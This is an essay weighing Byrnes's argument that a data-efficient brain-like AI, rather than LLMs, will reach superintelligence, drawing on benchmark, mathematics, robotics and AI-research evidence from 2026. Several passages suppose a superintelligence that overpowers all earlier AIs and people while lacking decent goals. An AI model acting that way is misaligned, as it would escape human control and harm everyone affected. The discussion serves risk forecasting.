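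Greenblatt replies that the distinction matters less than whether developers can use human data at all. LLMs that train on ordinary code from the internet get better at many other tasks, and he thinks people learn in a similar way but remember less. The history of Go programs gives some support to both views. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it practised against itself, so imitation helped produce an impressive early version. But in DeepMind's tests, a self-taught network took less than a day to overtake one trained on human games. Imitation seems to have helped at the start even though it wasn't needed to reach the highest level, and that early help is enough for progress to begin gradually.

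Byrnes has compared LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors, though he says the analogy is imperfect. Greenblatt points out that, on this analogy, LLMs would first do a substantial part of human work, and the new AI would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of computation. That would be a fast takeoff, but very different from the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

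Greenblatt gives about a 3 percent chance to the basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about 10 percent to a less extreme surprise, in which AI suddenly advances by at least two years' worth of ordinary progress before AIs can fully automate AI research. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3 percent applies only to the fastest part of Byrnes's range.

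Byrnes doubts that a few intermediate steps would make the outcome much safer. Even if mediocre AIs spread through the economy for some years before superintelligence arrives, he thinks the superintelligence could still outbid or crush them all. He also thinks that with three or even five steps, at least one would be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it. His argument is more about power than speed, and it depends on the older AIs and their owners being unable to catch up in time.

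### Practice and experiments

An AI that learns very well from each observation still has to make the observations. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that AIs improving themselves inside a data centre would not become generally superintelligent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. For example, he says the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems. An AI that trained only on such tests could keep raising its scores without getting much better at the work.

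Reed thinks companies lack records of how people do most jobs. Programmers leave their code on the internet, but the written material about negotiating or running a company is mostly description and advice. He says better data efficiency will "get you nowhere if the sum of relevant data is 0". He also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because some information doesn't exist until people act. For instance, nobody knows how many customers will buy a new product until someone offers it to them.

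This is a good argument against an isolated LLM, but a weaker one against the kind of learner Byrnes describes. People also start a new job with no data from it, and they learn from the first weeks of work. Byrnes says that to get an AI to run a restaurant, LLM developers would collect emails and files from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant, whereas his AI would learn as a human owner does. If a thousand copies each ran a restaurant for a month and could merge what they learned, they would have 83 years of experience between them.

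Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learner in a data centre. To tell which of two learning algorithms is better, they would need to test both on a wide range of real problems, like those our ancestors faced. Those problems didn't include restaurants or rockets, yet the human brain copes with both, so the test problems don't have to match the later tasks. But they may have to be as rich as our ancestors' physical and social world, and nobody knows whether games, robots and text are rich enough.

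How much a better learner would speed up a project depends on where the time goes:

total time = thinking time / *s* + waiting time / *e*

Here *s* is how many times faster the machine thinks, and *e* is how many times fewer rounds of experiments it needs. Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five of waiting for results. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast but needs as many rounds would finish in about five years. If it also chose and interpreted experiments well enough to need only a tenth as many rounds, it would finish in under seven months. So data efficiency can matter more than speed in fields where experiments take up most of the time.

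A more data-efficient AI can't shorten an individual experiment, though, or remove chance from the results. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who recover from 50 to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual standard of proof, a trial needs about 385 patients in each group, and even a perfect statistician with only the recovery data could do little better. If recovery takes a year, so does the trial. A better learner could work out from the biology which of a hundred drugs was worth testing and avoid the other 99 trials, but it would still have to test that drug.

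Mathematics needs no such trials, and programmers can test most software in seconds. AI research also depends on experiments, but they run on computers, where more chips or a more efficient algorithm can speed them up. A brain-like AI could therefore become superhuman in these fields while still waiting for its first results in medicine. Byrnes accepts that a superintelligence can't know things it has had no way to find out. He expects it could get money quickly and pay people to do physical work for it. That would let it run many experiments at once, though each would still take as long as before.

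## Whether language models get there first

Two objections to Byrnes's picture apply even if LLMs learn inefficiently. One is that LLMs may become superintelligent anyway, because companies can afford the waste. The other is that LLMs may become good enough at AI research to find the more efficient method themselves.

### Paying for the waste once

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines someone who has to read all the public code on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who would reach retirement age early in the training and, even once trained, could work on only one project at a time. An LLM developer can run the trained model in billions of sessions:

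cost per use = training cost ÷ number of uses + running cost

Suppose it costs $50 million to teach a model one skill, mostly in fees to experts who write examples. Spread over a billion uses, that is five cents per use. A method that needed a thousandth as much data would save the company almost all of the $50 million, but customers would hardly notice a saving of five cents per use.

If the skill comes up only 10,000 times, the same training adds $5,000 to the cost of each use. If nobody has ever done the task, there are no experts to hire. Patel accepts this limit. He says some jobs, including software engineering, involve unfamiliar problems every day, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now. A superintelligence would spend much of its time on things nobody had done before, so his argument is a better explanation of how LLM companies can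 make money than of how LLMs could surpass everyone.

For common office work, the evidence so far supports Patel. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on long professional assignments in OpenAI's tests, at less than a third of the cost. It answered 62.5 percent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts, which makes it useful but still too unreliable for work that nobody checks.

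### The imitation ceiling

Byrnes thinks LLMs can't go far beyond human knowledge, because they get most of their ability from imitating people. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he compares the two stages of training by how much each raises the chance of solving a problem. In his made-up example, imitation raises it from practically nothing (1 in 10¹⁰⁰ fits his figures) to 1 in 1,000, and RL raises it from there to 9 in 10. Counted in doublings, that is:

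- Imitation: log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322
- RL: log₂(0.9 ÷ 10⁻³) ≈ 10

Most of the 322 doublings go into producing readable text, so the comparison is weak evidence about where a model gets the ability to do research. RL can also matter much more on long problems. Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 percent of the time succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If RL raises the figure to 95 percent per step, the model succeeds 36 percent of the time, a gain of about 65 doublings. Byrnes says this isn't a "genuinely new" way of solving the problem, but someone who needs the problem solved would reasonably call it a new ability.

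His other evidence is that LLMs still reason in readable language. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, and RL generally rewards only the answer, so nothing in RL keeps the steps readable. He contrasts this with a teenager who takes a first course in number theory and years later understands research in the field. Her later notes would make no sense to her younger self, but RL has changed the steps LLMs write far less than that. One reader objects that human experts also put their insights into familiar words, even when the thinking behind them wasn't verbal. *RL in Name Only* gives Byrnes some support by arguing that the usual way of setting up RL for LLMs simplifies the problem so much that it hardly needs RL.

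Byrnes therefore expects LLMs to do well where people have left concepts to imitate or where a program can check the answers, and best where both are true. He says LLMs take in the knowledge people have built and then adjust it slightly, whereas AlphaZero learned Go and chess from scratch. If he is right, LLMs will level off somewhere near what humanity as a whole knows, which is still far more than any one person knows.

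Developers have ways of getting past this limit. Another of his readers suggests that companies already do more than reward right answers. For example, a person gives the model hints until it solves a problem, and the company then trains the model on the solution with the hints removed. Or the model works on a problem for a long time, writes hints for itself, and learns to solve it quickly, much as AlphaZero learned from its own searches. This works as long as someone can tell which solutions are right, which is easy in Go and mathematics but hard in business or politics.

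### Mathematics and longer tasks

Mathematics has both of the things Byrnes says LLMs need, and LLMs have improved at it extremely fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved about 98 percent of a corrected set of 43, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But the people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can go beyond human knowledge.

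Open problems are a better test. One is the unit distance conjecture, which comes from Paul Erdős's 1946 question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Byrnes says mathematicians could quickly understand the LLM's result on this conjecture using concepts they already had. He compares it to learning a stranger's name, which is new information but not a new way of thinking.

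In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In December, Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reported that researchers at Google and the University of Illinois had used Gemini to prove that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it, which is the three-dimensional case of a conjecture from 1957. The AI found the proof with little human help, and a second system translated it into Lean.

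The most ambitious claim is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a problem that may simply be hard. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He released only the Lean code, because a machine-written draft of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

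A few days later, Ekonomist's *Matematik dünyası bu iddiayı konuşuyor* reported that the code had passed some independent computer checks but mathematicians had not yet accepted the result. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, waits at least two years after publication before considering an award, as International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

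If the proof holds up, Byrnes's comparison with learning a name will look much weaker, since even Alpöge can't yet follow the whole proof. But that may be because of its length rather than any new concepts, and Alpöge chose the approach. Nakanune.ru quotes Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, as saying that AI still only solves problems that people have posed.

Outside mathematics, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an LLM's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the LLM completes half the time. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR says its current tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimate that the horizon is doubling about every four months. At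 that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in mid-2028, after seven more doublings.

This extrapolation assumes that a year-long task is just a longer version of a 16-hour one. Someone who spends a year on a project learns a great deal along the way, and their later work depends on it. Byrnes thinks LLMs can't do this kind of "figuring things out" over long periods, and METR's tasks are too short to show whether he is right.

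### Learning unfamiliar games

LLMs have read a lot of mathematics and code, so their success in those fields is weak evidence of how quickly they learn something new. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests this more directly. It consists of small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, work out their effects, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

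The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions they take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that tries every control hundreds of times may still finish a level, but it loses points for the extra actions. Each action gives the player a little information, so counting actions measures data efficiency within the game. The count doesn't include the computation a player uses between actions or what they learned before they started.

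In March, the best LLM score was only 0.50 percent. In May, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) reported even lower scores for two newer models. Scores then rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) is the source of the December figures.

| Model | When reported, in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
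| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. OpenAI had already tried these two settings in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with both settings on, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

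Memory seems to have been a large part of the problem. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning was set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter runs also took less time and used fewer tokens. The 99.9 percent therefore can't be compared with earlier models' scores on the Standard harness, though many news reports made that comparison. A fair comparison shows scores rising from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in six months, and to 81.2 percent by December.

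It is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. Human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next, which is closer to what the Provider Adapter allows. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it uses that harness to compare companies because it is the same for all of them.

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally needs about as few actions as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

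Astra managed this by building a model of each game. It recorded objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it invented as it played. In a separate test where it could write and run programs, it wrote one to find paths through a maze game with guards, then added others for fighting, predicting the guards' patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. Tsividis and colleagues' program also learned games quickly by planning inside a model, but people had built in its basic notions of objects and goals, whereas Astra learned such notions in training and wrote the rest itself.

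So LLMs can now learn at least some unfamiliar things from as little direct experience as people do. This is strong evidence against Bouchard's claim that scaling won't fix slow learning, although RL and better memory probably contributed as much as scale. But LLM training as a whole may not have become more data-efficient. Astra had already learned from a vast amount of text, which describes many games. Companies can also build thousands of similar games and train models on them. The test games are not public, so a model can't memorise them, but it can get used to this type of puzzle.

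Astra uses a lot of computation to play the games, even when it takes few actions. ARC Prize paid $17,000 to $50,000 for each of Astra's runs through the test games, and about $13 per game to the people who attempted them. ARC Prize estimates that powering a human brain for one game would use less than a tenth of a cent of electricity.

Smaller models have improved too. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which limits computing power, with a score of 72.56 percent. ARC Prize says an earlier version of the team's agent used an open LLM with 27 billion parameters. The team found that better base models helped and that hand-made tools made the agent worse. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score was 24 percent in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and has since risen to 91.25 percent. Faisal adds that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch,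 scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, compared with 8 percent for the Tiny Recursive Model a year earlier.

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) still thought AGI would need new ideas. After Astra's results, it called the model a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization, but not AGI. Unlike most real situations, the games have fixed goals and always respond the same way to the same action. People attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so each tests around ten minutes of learning, while Byrnes's doubts are about learning that takes months. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas, which is closer to the limit Byrnes has in mind.

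### Practice with a robot

Byrnes and Patel both point out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a similar test for LLMs from November 2026. Nine models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could save instructions for later. The rooms then changed for the real test.

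GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models could find their way around a warehouse, and Astra could also play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. They had particular trouble gripping. When they managed to put a box on a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms.

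This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, since people have written a lot about routes and piano keys but very little about how hard to grip a wet plate. The robot's controls may also have held the models back. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood up three bottles in 5 of 10 attempts. When researchers improved the control software and left the model unchanged, it succeeded every time, and the typical attempt took 4 minutes instead of nearly 17.

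### How much AI research AI does

Patel says the companies plan to handle the remaining jobs by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve data efficiency. He leaves open whether AIs that learn so inefficiently can do that.

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026. It also says Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully still needed human help, and people still decide what to research.

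In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the original researchers rejected both write-ups. The sample is very small and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that LLMs are better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones matter and what they show. Finding a new paradigm probably depends more on those decisions.

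If AI were already making research much faster, AI should be improving faster too. An index of AI capabilities by the research group Epoch AI rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 14 or 15 a year since 2024. The pace has therefore not doubled for any sustained period. AI might still be helping a lot if research is also getting harder, because the two effects would partly cancel out.

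AI has made some discoveries about AI. DeepMind's automated search found a learning rule that beat human-designed ones on Atari games. In 2025, DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which LLMs propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. One of its improvements cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. These discoveries improve existing methods, but none comes close to a new paradigm.

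LLMs might still be well suited to finding a data-efficient method, because a computer can measure success. The Slowrun competition already gives methods a single score for learning from a fixed amount of text. Faisal reports ARC Prize's view that leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once people have stated them precisely, so thousands of LLM agents could try ideas day and night. This works best if partial success raises the score. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method does nothing impressive until its last essential part is in place, the scores would give the agents little guidance. A competition on text would also miss a method that needs rewards or a body.

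### If an LLM makes the discovery

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he expects people to find the new paradigm. He thinks LLMs will help in the way that Google and PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, already do. That comparison looked more reasonable in June 2025 than it does now, because LLMs have since apparently proved a conjecture with little human help, which PyTorch can't do. But proving a conjecture someone else stated is different from realising that a whole field has been looking in the wrong place.

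Byrnes also replies that he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery. He worries about what happens afterwards, when a cheap and far more powerful kind of AI exists and nobody knows how to give it decent goals. If the algorithm needs little computation, that will be true even if an LLM discovers it.

Who finds the algorithm could still affect how dangerous the situation is. The companies with the most computing power can run the most LLM researchers, so they would probably find it first, and they could keep it secret while they tested it. If an academic found it and published the code, tens of thousands of groups might have it at once. LLMs capable of the discovery could also help study how to control the new AI. But they could bring the discovery forward by years, leaving people less time to prepare. Byrnes wants more time, so he has a reason to care whether LLMs make the discovery, even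 if the algorithm is the same.

### What would change the picture

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that people would probably find out "quite soon" whether LLMs can reach superintelligence. He has made few predictions that would settle the question, but his argument suggests several tests:

| Test | Result that would favour LLMs | Result that would favour Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| First scores on ARC-AGI-4 | High before companies have trained on similar tasks | Close to zero until they have |
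| An LLM trained only on text from before 1905 | It works out the theory of relativity | It only recombines what physicists had already written |
| New mathematics from LLMs | Mathematicians need years to learn its concepts | They can follow it with existing textbooks |
| Housework with an unfamiliar robot | An LLM learns it in a few hours of practice | It needs vast numbers of recorded demonstrations |
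| Building a company with $1 billion in annual revenue | An LLM does it without help | People keep having to step in |

LLMs are a long way from passing the last test. Faisal's news site, Paktechstan, also reported in December that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that all 15 businesses lost money. Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, so a year-long trial would be more informative.

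Another useful measure is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before any RL. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published this measure for its models over time. If models keep getting better at research while their text prediction hardly improves, more of their ability must come from something other than imitating human text.

The clearest sign that LLMs could discover the new paradigm would be an LLM designing a training method that needs hundreds of times less data than the best human design. A weaker sign would be researchers starting to accept papers that agents write about open-ended questions. If LLM agents spend several years and billions of dollars on data efficiency and reduce the data needed by only a few percent, that would be evidence that they can't make this kind of discovery, or that there is no simple algorithm to find.
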